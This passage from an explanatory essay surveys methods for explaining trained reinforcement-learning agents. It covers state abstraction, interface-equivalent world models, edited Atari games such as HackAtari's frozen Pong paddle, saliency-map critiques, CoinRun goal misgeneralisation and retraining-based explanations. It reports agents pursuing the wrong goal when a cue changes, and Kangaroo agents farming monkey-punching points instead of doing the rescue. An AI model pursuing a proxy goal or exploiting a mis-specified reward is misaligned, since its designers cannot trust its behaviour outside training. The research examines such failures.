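K_r is the largest error in any reward, K_p is the largest total error in the transition probabilities for any state and action, and δ is the range of rewards in the small MDP. In the corridor with unreliable steps, we can still merge the mirror images by averaging the two success rates to 85%. This gives K_r = 0.05, K_p = 0.1 and δ = 0.85, so the bound on the loss at γ = 0.9 is 8.65, although a run can't earn more than 1. The true loss is zero, because walking towards the goal is still best. Ravindran and Barto note that this can happen because an optimal policy depends only on how the actions rank, not on their exact values.

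They also point out that an approximate homomorphism exists between any two MDPs, so finding one is no evidence that a simplification is good. The simplification has to be judged by the size of its errors. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008) measure these errors with a distance between pairs of states, which is zero exactly when a homomorphism could merge the two. This distance bounds the difference between the states' optimal values more tightly than earlier distances based on bisimulation.

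### An agent that follows the lamp

Suppose the lamp was red during training whenever the goal was on the left and blue whenever it was on the right. The lamp is then a shortcut, like the delivery robot's yellow stripe, and real agents pick up such cues. A policy that follows the lamp behaves differently from one that follows the goal only when the lamp's color doesn't match the goal's position, for example when the goal is on the left and the lamp is blue.

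The 8-state corridor has no lamp, so to run a lamp-following agent in it, a researcher has to add a lamp of some colour to the image. If the lamp is red, the agent always walks left and reaches the goal in half of the runs. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the agent prefers to go left. The 4-state version has no left or right, so the researcher could not use it to describe such a preference.

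The merged states have identical optimal action values, so ε is 0 and the bound on lost value is also 0. The bound is correct, but it applies to the best policy for the small corridor, and this agent has a different policy. The 8-state corridor preserves the solution to the task but not the agent's reason for what it does. Training a new agent there wouldn't recover that reason, since the new agent could learn only to look for the goal. Researchers do, however, use transformed environments and retraining to explain other unexpected policies.

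### Keeping everything the agent can observe

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) aim to simplify the simulated worlds in which people test AI agents before deployment, without assuming anything about the agent. The title alludes to the thought experiment in which a computer feeds a brain in a vat the signals it would have received from a real body. If the signals respond to the brain's outputs in the right way, the brain can't tell the difference. It follows that only three things about an environment can matter to an agent: the actions available to it, the outcomes it can observe (including rewards), and the statistical relation between the two.

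Rosas and colleagues call this relation the interface. Formally, it is the collection of probabilities p(y₀, …, y_t | a₀, a₁, …) of each sequence of outcomes y given each sequence of actions a. They mostly study interfaces in which later actions can't affect earlier outcomes.

A world model is a candidate mechanism behind an interface. It adds a sequence of states s₀, s₁, … that must meet two conditions. First, given the present state and action, the present outcome must not depend on the earlier history. Second, given what has happened so far, future actions must carry no information about past and present states. Many world models can produce the same interface. For example, an agent's screen could show the same corridor whether the image came from a camera or a computer program.

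A transducer is a world model that a computer can run one step at a time. It has a set of states, a distribution for the first state, and a rule κ(y, s′ | a, s), which gives the probability that action a in state s produces outcome y and leads to state s′. To simulate the environment, the computer takes the agent's action, draws an outcome and a next state from κ, shows the agent the outcome, and repeats. Every interface of this kind has at least one transducer, because the state can be a complete record of the past. Rosas and colleagues compare that model to Funes, the Borges character who can't forget anything.

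Bisimulation can also find a smaller transducer, but the condition now covers outcomes as well as rewards. Two states can share a group only if, for every action a, outcome y and group C, taking a in either state has the same probability of both producing y and leading to C. Merging the states in each group preserves the interface exactly.

In the corridor, this condition means the lamp can't be removed. The agent sees the lamp's colour, so the colour is part of the outcome. States with a red lamp and states with a blue one therefore produce different outcomes and can't share a group, even though the colour doesn't affect movement or reward, so all 16 states remain. If the agent had a black-and-white camera on which the two colours looked the same, the lamp could be removed and 8 states would be enough.

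The condition would also require keeping a scratch on the wall, whether or not the agent notices it. An interface-equivalent environment is equivalent for every possible agent, so it can't leave out what one particular agent ignores. Using one therefore protects well against losing the real cause of a behaviour but helps little in finding it.

An equivalent environment can be much smaller than the original when the agent's senses are limited. Rosas and colleagues describe a robot with a deck of 13 cards, which can be in any of 13! (about 6.2 billion) orders. The robot sees only whether the top card is red or black, and at each step it either moves that card to the bottom or shuffles the deck. Rosas and colleagues argue that a model needs to track only the numbers of red and black cards seen since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13² = 169 states. These counts are enough to predict the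 next colour during the first pass through the deck. After 13 moves the same cards come round again, so an exact model also has to remember the order of the colours, which brings the total to at most about 16,000 states.

### Smaller models and what they cost

The model that tracks colours describes what the robot could know about the deck, not how the cards are arranged. Rosas and colleagues generalise this idea with the ε-transducer, whose name has nothing to do with the ε in the error bound. It treats two histories h and h′ as the same state whenever

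p(future outcomes | h, future actions) = p(future outcomes | h′, future actions)

for every possible sequence of future actions and outcomes. It is the canonical form of an interface. A world model is predictive if its states contain no information about the future beyond what the history already provides, and merging equivalent states in any predictive model always leads to the ε-transducer. No predictive model is smaller. The ε-transducer thus sets the limit on what any agent could learn about its environment from its own actions and observations.

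This limit helps explain how an agent could come to follow the lamp. In the training version of the corridor, where the goal and lamp always matched, only 8 of the 16 states occurred. The ε-transducer for that version has no state with a mismatch, so even an agent that had learned everything about it could not have known what happens when the goal and lamp differ.

A model that isn't predictive can be smaller than the ε-transducer. Some finite worlds require an ε-transducer with infinitely many states, because an agent's estimate of a hidden state can keep taking new values. Bisimulation also doesn't always find the smallest model, since it can only merge states that behave identically. Suppose the probability of every possible future from state D equals its probability from A plus its probability from B minus its probability from C. D is then redundant, but bisimulation can't remove it because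 no other state behaves identically.

To remove states like D, Rosas and colleagues allow quasi-probabilities, numbers that add up to 1 but may be negative. D then becomes a mixture of A, B and C with weights 1, 1 and −1. If a finite model has this kind of redundancy, a linear transformation can always shrink it, and the smaller model still gives the correct probability for every sequence of outcomes. But a computer can't sample a state with probability −1, so nobody can simulate a run of the states or say what situation the environment is in at a given moment.

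Some researchers want to work backwards from a bad outcome. If a forklift has trapped the delivery robot, for instance, they may want to know which earlier positions made this likely. A reversible transducer can run in both directions and still produce the same interface. This is possible only if the previous state depends on the present state and the last action alone:

p(s_t | s_{t+1}, all actions) = p(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t)

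The corridor fails this test. If the goal is on the right and the agent is in the leftmost cell after a step left, it may have come from the second cell or already been against the wall, and its earlier steps affect which is more likely. The deck of cards also fails, because shuffling destroys the previous order, but it would pass if the robot could only move cards from top to bottom and from bottom to top. When no reversible model exists, researchers can use the recorded actions and outcomes to calculate the probability of each starting state. Those probabilities may not be enough to regenerate the interface, but researchers can use them to identify dangerous starting conditions.

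Together, these results show a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, and no single world model is best for every purpose. A quasi-probability model saves the most memory, but its states correspond to nothing a person could recognise. The ε-transducer shows what an agent could learn, but may be much larger. A reversible model helps trace causes, though it exists only for some environments.

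The best model for explaining a trained agent depends on the question. A fixed-agent test needs an environment that produces actual observations and has parts the researcher can recognise and change, so an ordinary transducer is usually best, even if it is larger than necessary. The ε-transducer is better for asking whether training could have taught the agent to tell the goal from the lamp. The most compact model is a poor choice for either purpose, because a researcher learns nothing about the corridor from finding that the weight −1 on state C makes a difference.

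### Models of the agent and environment together

An interface covers every action an agent could take, including those a particular agent never takes. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of model. An environment model predicts observations from actions, an agent model predicts actions from observations, and a joint model predicts the actions and observations that occur when a particular agent interacts with a particular environment.

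The three models can differ greatly in size. In Baltieri and colleagues' example, the environment has a hidden state, 0 or 1, and the agent gets a noisy reading of it at each step. One action resets the state by a fair coin flip and the other holds it fixed. An agent that kept holding would collect more and more evidence about the state, so a full environment model has to distinguish infinitely many levels of confidence. They then connect a simple controller that holds once or twice after each reset, and the joint model has only five states. An environment model restricted to the controller's actual behaviour has five states plus a sixth that collects every action the controller would never take at that point.

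They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted environment model, and that it also determines an agent model restricted to observations that actually occur. A small model learned from recordings of an agent may therefore be simple because of the agent's habits rather than the environment. It could fail as soon as the agent did something new.

The lamp example shows why the restriction matters for explanation. During training, an agent that follows the lamp and one that follows the goal produce identical records. Their joint models are the same, and so are their restricted agent models, since these make no prediction for a goal on the left with a blue lamp. Their unrestricted agent models each have a single state, because neither policy needs memory, and differ only in which way the agent steps when the goal and lamp don't match. A researcher can't learn this from any number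 of training records and has to test the agent on a mismatch.

Baltieri and colleagues relate their restriction to on-policy bisimulation, or π-bisimulation, which compares states only by the actions a given policy takes in them. In the full corridor, this method would keep the lamp for an agent that follows it. With the goal on the left, that agent steps from the second cell onto the goal if the lamp is red and away from it if the lamp is blue, so the two states don't match. For an agent that follows the goal, the method would drop the lamp. The resulting environment contains what the agent responds to and little else, which is close to what an explanation needs. But applying the method requires already knowing what the agent does in the mismatched states, so it can't replace the experiment.

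### Why language-model agents are out of reach

None of these methods can give an exactly equivalent small environment for an agent that reads email, searches the web and runs programs, partly because the agent can observe so many different things. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens. States that produce different messages can't share a group, even if the messages differ only in the spelling of a sender's name. Abel and colleagues observe that often no two situations in an environment are identical, and this is nearly always true of text.

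The state also has to include much of the history. A colleague's reply may depend on something the agent wrote forty messages earlier, so two conversations that look alike now can continue differently. Checking the condition for bisimulation would also require knowing the probability of every possible reply from every person, website and program the agent might deal with. No one knows these probabilities, whereas in the corridor a researcher can read the probabilities off the rules.

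Rosas and colleagues suggest approximate methods as a next step, but note that merging states that are only similar distorts the interface. If the distortion is small, a limited guarantee is still possible. Suppose that after any history, the next observation in the two environments could be made to agree 99% of the time. Over 50 steps, the same agent would then have at least a 0.99⁵⁰ chance, about 60%, of seeing and doing the same things in both. This requires identical observations that occur with nearly the right frequency. An invented email that only resembles a real one doesn't count as agreement, because the agent may respond to a single changed word.

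Replacing a company's correspondence with a dozen invented emails in a test changes the interface in many ways. Researchers can't work out from the mathematics which of these changes affect the agent's behavior, so they need to run experiments on the agent itself.

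## Changing the environment and keeping the trained agent

The most direct experiment is the fixed-agent test, which changes the environment but not the trained agent. It has four steps:

1. Name the cue that the agent may be relying on, and write down how it should behave without that cue if the suspicion is right and if it is wrong.
2. Remove the cue, or freeze it so that it carries no information, and change nothing else.
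3. Run the agent with learning switched off, for enough episodes that luck averages out.
4. Run it again with a control edit, which changes about as much of the environment but leaves the cue alone.

To test an agent that follows a lamp in a corridor, a researcher would change the lamp's colour and, as a control, might repaint a patch of wall of the same size. The control is needed because a neural network can fail on any image unlike those it trained on. If repainting the wall harms the agent's performance as much as changing the lamp does, the researcher has learned that the network is fragile, but little about how the lamp affects the agent's behaviour.

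### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent controls the right-hand paddle and the game's program controls the left-hand one. A side scores when the other misses, and the first to 21 points wins, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. Good agents win by 18 points or more.

An importance map, also called a saliency map, is a heat map over the screen showing which regions most affect a network's output. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made such maps for agents that play Pong. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sensible player.

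They also built agents called SCoBots, whose decisions a person can read. A SCoBot lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distances, and chooses an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on those numbers. In Pong, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's program makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay, so the two heights have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

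Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle in Pong invisible but let it keep playing. SCoBots and ordinary deep networks trained on normal Pong both fell to the level of random play.

Hiding the opponent's paddle is a drastic edit because it removes something that was on the screen throughout training. Freezing the paddle is milder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, froze it by editing the game's memory while the game ran. Whenever the ball's horizontal speed was positive, meaning it was heading for the agent, they overwrote the opponent's height with its previous value. The paddle then stood still until the agent hit the ball. Everything stayed visible, and the ball moved by the same rules as before.

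An agent trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15, although an agent that tracked the ball should have played as well as before. Four of the other five deep agents also went from winning to losing heavily. The exception was IMPALA, which has a more complex network. It was a weaker player to begin with, but its winning margin only fell from 9 points to 6, so an agent can learn Pong without depending heavily on the opponent's movement.

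The fall in score shows that most of these agents depended on the opponent moving. The more specific claim, that they read the ball's height from the paddle, rests on the SCoBots' decision tree and on the near-perfect correlation. Further support comes from new SCoBots that Delfosse and colleagues trained after removing the opponent from the list of objects. These could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible paddle. The evidence is strongest for SCoBots. Nobody can read a deep network's decisions in the same way, so for the deep networks the explanation is inferred from the same failures.

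### Importance maps as a source of hypotheses

The saliency maps in Pong may have correctly identified the ball, the opponent and the agent's own paddle as affecting the output, but a saliency map doesn't show how the network uses the regions it highlights. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already examined this problem in other Atari games. In 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, and only three of those claims had further experimental evidence.

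Part of the difficulty with saliency maps is how researchers make them. A common method blurs or masks a small region of the image and measures the change in the output. This changes the pixels but not the game state, and often produces an image the game could never show. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game state and had the game render the new image. They used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games where researchers can set the position of every object.

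In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and a gap through the wall, or tunnel, lets the ball bounce around behind it and destroy many more. A popular claim was that agents learn to aim at tunnels, and saliency maps do highlight the area around them. If the agent had a general concept of a tunnel, the same pattern should appear when the whole wall shifts sideways or the scene is mirrored. It did not appear, and the highlighting depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

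In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could in principle use the score to tell where it is in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every so often, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it at one value, and making it count down from 3,000. All four changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier, so its play depended on the score. However, the score's saliency stayed almost the same, even when the agent's play got much worse. Atrey and colleagues needed no intervention to reject a third claim, that enemies become more salient as they get closer, because the recorded distances and saliencies showed no substantial correlation.

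"Exploratory Not Explanatory: Counterfactual Analysis of Saliency Maps for Deep Reinforcement Learning" recommends stating claims based on saliency maps in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, therefore the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. Researchers can then use each part to identify something to change and something to measure. The paper also distinguishes edits that preserve the concept under study from "fat-hand" edits, which unintentionally change other relevant things. For example, moving a character also changes its distance from every enemy.

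### Thirty-two variants of seventeen games

The frozen paddle comes from HackAtari, Blüml and colleagues' collection of more than 224 variants of 33 Atari games. The games' source code is proprietary, so HackAtari has to change them through the console's memory. Once someone has found the memory cell that holds, for instance, a car's speed, a short program overwrites that cell during play, which hardly slows the game down.

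Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games and 32 variants, with one to four variants per game. The six deep agents were PPO, IMPALA, DQN (which learns to estimate the value of each action) and three descendants of DQN (MDQN, C51 and i-DQN). They also tested several object-centric agents, which receive masks or lists of objects instead of the raw image. All the agents had trained only on the normal games, the deep ones for 200 million frames. Each agent played 30 episodes of every version.

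Scores in different games are not comparable, and an edit can make points easier or harder to get for everyone. The study therefore subtracts the score of a player that acts at random. If M is the agent's score and R the random player's, and M′ and R′ are their scores on the variant, the performance change is:

PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

A random player loses Pong by about 20.6 points whether or not the paddle is frozen. Freezing the paddle reduces PPO's advantage over the random player from 38.6 points to 5.6, a drop of 85%, while IMPALA's advantage drops by only 10%.

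All the agents did worse over the full set of variants. The SCoBots dropped least overall, by about 20%, and IMPALA's average stayed above the level of expert human players. Access to objects helped mainly with changes in appearance. In Boxing, for example, an agent that saw only binary masks of the objects scored 96 whether its boxer was the usual colour or red, while PPO fell from 99 to −1. Most gameplay changes still hurt the object-centric agents badly.

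### The comparison with people

Blüml and colleagues wanted variants that make a game easier, so that a harder task couldn't explain a fall in score. To check that the variants were easier, they had people play 15 of the games and one variant of each. Every participant practised a normal game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played its variant for 15. The paper gives two figures, 128 and 134, for how many of the 160 people who completed the study were included in the analysis.

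People did better on 13 of the 15 variants. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of them, and the other deep agents lost more. These are some of the average scores, with the normal game first:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes after its return | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
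| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| BankHeist: police cars replace two banks | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| MsPacman: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People did worse in only two games, BankHeist and MsPacman. In BankHeist, the extra police cars chase the player constantly and each robbery is worth more, so the result depends on how well the player escapes. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people did worse in MsPacman because they were tired or had learned a safe route that didn't work in the new maze. The second explanation resembles the study's criticism of the agents. Neither variant is clearly a simplification, although people lost a much smaller share of their score than the agents did.

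IMPALA's count of 10 also includes Bowling, which is a doubtful case. IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62 when only the top two pins were in play. This counts as a large fall under the formula because a random player scores about 90 on that variant.

The comparison favours people. They always played the variant last, after up to half an hour of practice. The study's sample instruction page, for Freeway, also told players that all the cars had stopped, which the agents were not told. And people started as beginners with plenty of room to improve, while PPO's 99 in Boxing was already almost perfect. These differences make the gap between people and agents a poor measure of how differently they adapt, though they don't explain why an agent's score would drop from 99 to −1.

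### Simple for people, unfamiliar to the agent

According to Blüml and colleagues, the agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. They argue that if an edit makes a game no harder, a large fall in score must come from flawed reasoning. But their experiment measured difficulty for people, and a variant that is simpler for a person can still be off-distribution for the agent. A person knows that a stationary car is harmless, but an agent trained on 200 million frames of moving traffic has never had to act in front of one, and nothing in its training determined what it should do there.

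In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) reasonably assume that agents fail more often on harder tasks, such as landing a spacecraft that starts out moving faster, but they also cite earlier experiments in which an agent passed a difficult test and failed an easier one. When they mapped the starting conditions that made agents fail, they found both solid blocks and isolated points, so a single edited environment might happen to hit one of the isolated points.

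The results for Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, show how hard it is to say why an agent fails. HackAtari has two variants in which every car stops, and they differ in where the cars end up. PPO scored 8 on the first and 39 on the second, compared with 31 in normal traffic, while IMPALA scored 35 on the first and 11 on the second. If either agent couldn't deal with stationary cars, it should have scored poorly on both. Their play must depend on something more specific, perhaps the positions of the cars, but we can't tell what from the scores.

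Colour changes are also ambiguous because PPO receives images in greyscale. Making a boxer red changes only its brightness in those images, so two boxers that a person can easily tell apart may be very similar in the network's input.

In Kangaroo, the agent's failure probably has little to do with perception. The player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor and rescue her baby, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents therefore learn to stay there and punch. When the monkeys are removed, the agents lose their source of reward and their score falls to zero. This shows that they never learned to carry out the rescue, but it would be misleading to say that they misunderstood the game, because they were maximising the reward that its designers chose.

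It is risky to say that an agent "misunderstood" something. Atrey and colleagues collected one claim that an agent had noticed a diver and mistaken it for an enemy, and they object that it is unclear what experiment could prove such a claim false. A fall in score after an edit to the game shows that the agent's success depended on something the edit changed. This refutes the idea that an agent with a high score must have mastered the game as people understand it, but it doesn't show which change mattered or that the agent was using a shortcut.

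### Runs that would separate the explanations

Graded edits change the same feature by different amounts. HackAtari has a short series of them for Space Invaders, which shifts the player's shields to the right by one or three pixels. DQN's score fell from 4,173 in the original game to 1,314 with the one-pixel shift and 475 with the three-pixel shift. PPO's scores were 1,406, 1,533 and 1,158. DQN therefore seems to depend on the exact position of the shields far more than PPO does, though DQN's scores varied a lot between episodes.

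In Pong, a researcher could test the proposed mechanism more precisely by making the opponent follow the ball with a delay of 2, 5, 10 or 20 frames. If the agent reads the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, its own paddle should also arrive late and miss by a distance that grows with the delay. If the unfamiliar image merely disrupts the network, we have no reason to expect its errors to follow that pattern.

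In Breakout, turning the paddle and ball red cut PPO's score from 391 to 4. As a control, turning all the bricks red instead gave a score of 413. The bricks cover a much larger part of the screen, so the network can tolerate a big colour change if it is confined to them. This makes general fragility a less likely explanation for the drop. Recolouring the paddle and ball one at a time would help show whether the network needs the paddle, the ball or both to have their usual brightness.

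Comparing actions is often more informative than comparing scores, because a score adds up thousands of decisions and one early death can ruin it. A researcher could pause Pong with the ball near the top of the screen, place the opponent's paddle near the bottom, and record the probability that the agent moves up or down. Repeating this for many combinations of ball and paddle heights would show how much the policy depends on each. For Kangaroo, a record of the agent's actions would show whether it keeps punching where the monkeys used to be or wanders aimlessly.

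It also helps to look for situations in which the cues differ without any edit. The opponent's paddle in Pong follows the ball with a slight delay, so there must be moments in normal play when the two are at noticeably different heights. If the agent also moves to the height of the opponent's paddle at those moments, the result can't be due to an unnatural image.

Memory edits can only change what the game stores in memory, which rules out some of these experiments. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by rewriting the games from scratch, more than 45 so far. A researcher can then edit the source code to, for example, move the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions the original game doesn't keep in memory. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games again mostly did worse on modified versions and rarely did better.

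But rewriting a game also changes it. The JAXtari paper warns that policies are so sensitive to small implementation details that an agent can't simply move from the original games to the rewritten ones. It therefore trains new agents in the rewritten games before testing them. Someone who wants to explain an existing agent would still have to use the original game, or first show that the agent behaves the same way in the rewritten one.

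### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels, so an agent has to learn general skills. But the coin is always at the far right, so heading for the coin and heading right are equally good policies.

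Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. They still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, which distinguishes this result from many of those in HackAtari. Langosco and colleagues call it a failure of capability when an agent breaks down in an unfamiliar environment and dies or gets stuck, and "goal misgeneralisation" when it keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

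They also define the difference mathematically. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what an agent does in a run. They compare two probabilities:

- p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R. This is the chance of the trajectory if the system is pursuing some goal.
- p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible fixed policies d. This is its chance if the system follows a rule with no particular goal.

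The weights η are the prior plausibilities of the goals and rules. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but p_agt is larger than p_dev on average. On a small grid, a trajectory that led to the goal's old position was more than 99.9% likely to come from a goal-directed agent, while one that got stuck was about 7% likely to. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers had to judge from the agent's behaviour.

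An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than this baseline, so they may not have ignored it completely. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, shows why this control is needed. Its standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the first figure would look like partial success. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

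The agent could still have been either moving right or heading for the wall, because the coin in training was always next to a wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made another edit that let the character pass through the final wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so its policy was to move right.

PPO also trains a second component, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. In the same agent, the critic had learned something different from the policy. It gave its highest values to situations just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The wall experiment therefore shows what the policy responds to, but not everything the network has learned.

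A related maze experiment tested whether an agent relied more on colour or shape. The agent had learned to go to a yellow line, and the test maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which shows that colour influenced it more than shape. This design avoids a weakness of removing a cue, because the agent can show a preference by acting competently instead of by failing.

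*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found the same behaviour. It also found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level went for coins anywhere in a level. In the original experiments, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. The last two findings required training new agents.

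## Retraining the agent in a changed environment

Edits to a trained CoinRun agent showed that its policy was to move right. Only training new agents in levels where the coin was sometimes elsewhere could show that the coin's fixed position had helped produce that policy.

A retraining test needs a comparison group of new agents trained the same way in the unchanged environment. If the two groups reliably differ, the changed feature affects which policy the agents learn.

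The forklifts affected the delivery robot's training but make no difference to its finished policy. The yellow stripe may affect the finished policy even though it wasn't needed in training. If the robot's makers erase the stripe from the simulation and train a new robot, it will probably still learn to avoid the loading bay, because forklifts still trap robots there and it can recognise the bay by its doors.

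### Finding what the observer overlooked

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses retraining to explain why an agent, called the actor, behaves differently from what an observer expected. The explainer has a model of the environment, possibly an incomplete one, and a list of permitted changes to it, called transforms. It searches by applying transforms and retraining the actor in each changed environment, and stops when the new policy does what the observer expected. The transforms that achieve this point to what the observer had overlooked.

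In their example, a taxi has to pick up a passenger on a small grid with walls. The observer expects it to drive towards the passenger, but it goes to a fuel station first. The explainer lets the taxi pass through walls and retrains it, and it still goes to the station, so the walls don't explain the detour. The explainer then lets the taxi move without fuel. After retraining, it drives straight to the passenger, which suggests that the observer didn't know about the fuel limit.

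An example with invented numbers shows why removing the walls and removing the fuel limit have different effects. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and uses one unit of fuel, and a delivery gives a reward of 20. The taxi starts with 8 units of fuel. The passenger is 5 steps ahead, the destination is 7 steps beyond the passenger, and the station is 2 steps behind the taxi. The direct trip takes 12 steps, so the taxi would run out of fuel. The detour to the station makes the trip 16 steps, for a total reward of 4. Without walls, the direct trip might shrink to 10 steps, but the taxi still can't complete it on 8 units. Without the fuel limit, the taxi can complete the direct trip for a total reward of 8, compared with 4 for the detour.

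Formally, the observer's expectation is a partial policy π̃, which names an action for some states and leaves the rest open. A function φ translates the original states into those of the changed environment, and ψ does the same for actions. The retrained policy π′ satisfies the expectation if, for every state s that π̃ covers,

π′(φ(s)) = ψ(π̃(s)).

If several sequences of transforms pass this test, the explainer should choose the one that changes the environment least. Finkelstein and colleagues measured this by counting changes to single elements of the MDP. Their experiments used five types of transform:

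- Merging states, as in the state abstractions described earlier, makes the environment ignore a feature such as the fuel level.
- Likely-outcome determinisation keeps only the most probable result of an action and makes it certain.
- All-outcome determinisation splits an action with several possible results into several actions with one certain result each, so the agent can choose the result it wants.
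- Precondition relaxation lets an action work when its usual condition doesn't hold, such as driving with an empty tank.
- Delete relaxation ignores any effect that makes a true statement false. Once "the taxi has fuel" is true, for instance, it stays true.

For the delivery robot, likely-outcome determinisation would remove the 20% chance of a trap. The value of the short route would rise from 0.723 to 0.904, above the long route's 0.778, so a retrained robot should cut through the loading bay. An observer who had expected the short route would learn that the detour was a response to risk.

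### How well the search works

The search can take a lot of compute. With 20 transforms and at most three in a sequence, there are 20 + 20 × 19 + 20 × 19 × 18 = 7,240 sequences, and each one requires retraining the agent. Finkelstein and colleagues trained their agents for between 600,000 and a million episodes per environment.

The experiments compared three versions of the search, all limited to three transforms. The basic version tries the smallest changes first and trains from scratch each time. The second starts from a policy the agent has already learned and first gathers new experience near whatever has changed. The third also applies related transforms as a group, and skips the individual ones if the group has no effect. Skipping them saves time but can miss an explanation, for example if one change in the group makes the short route better and another makes it worse.

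The tests covered 12 environments, including the taxi, a slippery frozen lake and several planning puzzles. In the single-agent tasks, the basic search agreed best with the observer's expectations, but in one puzzle it took more than seven times as long as the third version. The third version reached 84% agreement in its worst environment. In the two tasks with several agents, it was again the fastest, but its agreement was up to 10% lower.

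The observers in these experiments were simulated. The experimenters gave each one an incomplete or inaccurate model of the environment, such as one without the fuel limit, and a planning program computed the best policy for that model. The results therefore show that the search can usually find an environment in which the agent acts as the observer expects, but not that a person would find the answer helpful. A person may also expect behavior that isn't the best policy for any model on the explainer's list.

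### From a whole policy to a named behaviour

Most people who ask about an agent have one habit in mind, such as a car that follows too closely. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, went through three earlier surveys of explanation methods and counted 192 papers that explain whole policies, 105 that explain single actions, and none that explain a behaviour the user has specified. They define a behaviour as any function m that assigns a number to a policy, where a higher number means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For the delivery robot, m could be the average probability of turning away over a fixed set of camera images taken at the entrance to the loading bay.

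Rachum and colleagues use the example of a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. At each step the car gains up to 0.4 in reward for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right, and it loses 1 for a collision. Early in training, the car learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. Later it learned to speed up and crashed more often. They measured this tendency in six hand-picked situations where steering left, steering right or accelerating leads to a crash within two steps. They attribute the change to the reward, because the car gained more from the extra speed than it lost from the crashes.

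That explanation is plausible, and a retraining test could check it: train new cars without the speed reward and see whether m still rises. Rachum and colleagues don't run such a test or implement any explanation method, but they show on paper how to adapt three existing ones. The closest to a retraining test is data attribution, which estimates how much each piece of training experience pushed the policy towards the behaviour:

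influence = ∇m · ∇L

Here ∇m is the direction of change in the network's weights that would increase the behaviour, and ∇L is the gradient of the training loss for that piece of experience. This takes much less computation than training again. But it covers only one round of training, so it misses cases where an early change led the agent to collect different experience later.

A behaviour measure m also makes retraining tests more flexible, since it can show that a habit has weakened without disappearing. It is safer to measure m in situations that both the original and the retrained agents met in training, because a picture of a forklift, for example, is off-distribution for a robot trained without forklifts.

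Other recent methods do not change the environment's rules. *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (2023) looks for the smallest change to a policy that would give it a target score. For a two-legged walker that partly kneeled, raising the target produced a faster, more upright walk, while lowering it made the kneeling worse. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) keeps the trained agent unchanged and looks for a similar situation in which it would act differently. The paper applies this to an agent that moves hire bikes between five stations. These methods describe how a policy could differ or where its decisions change, but not what in training produced it.

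### Letting an optimiser design the environment

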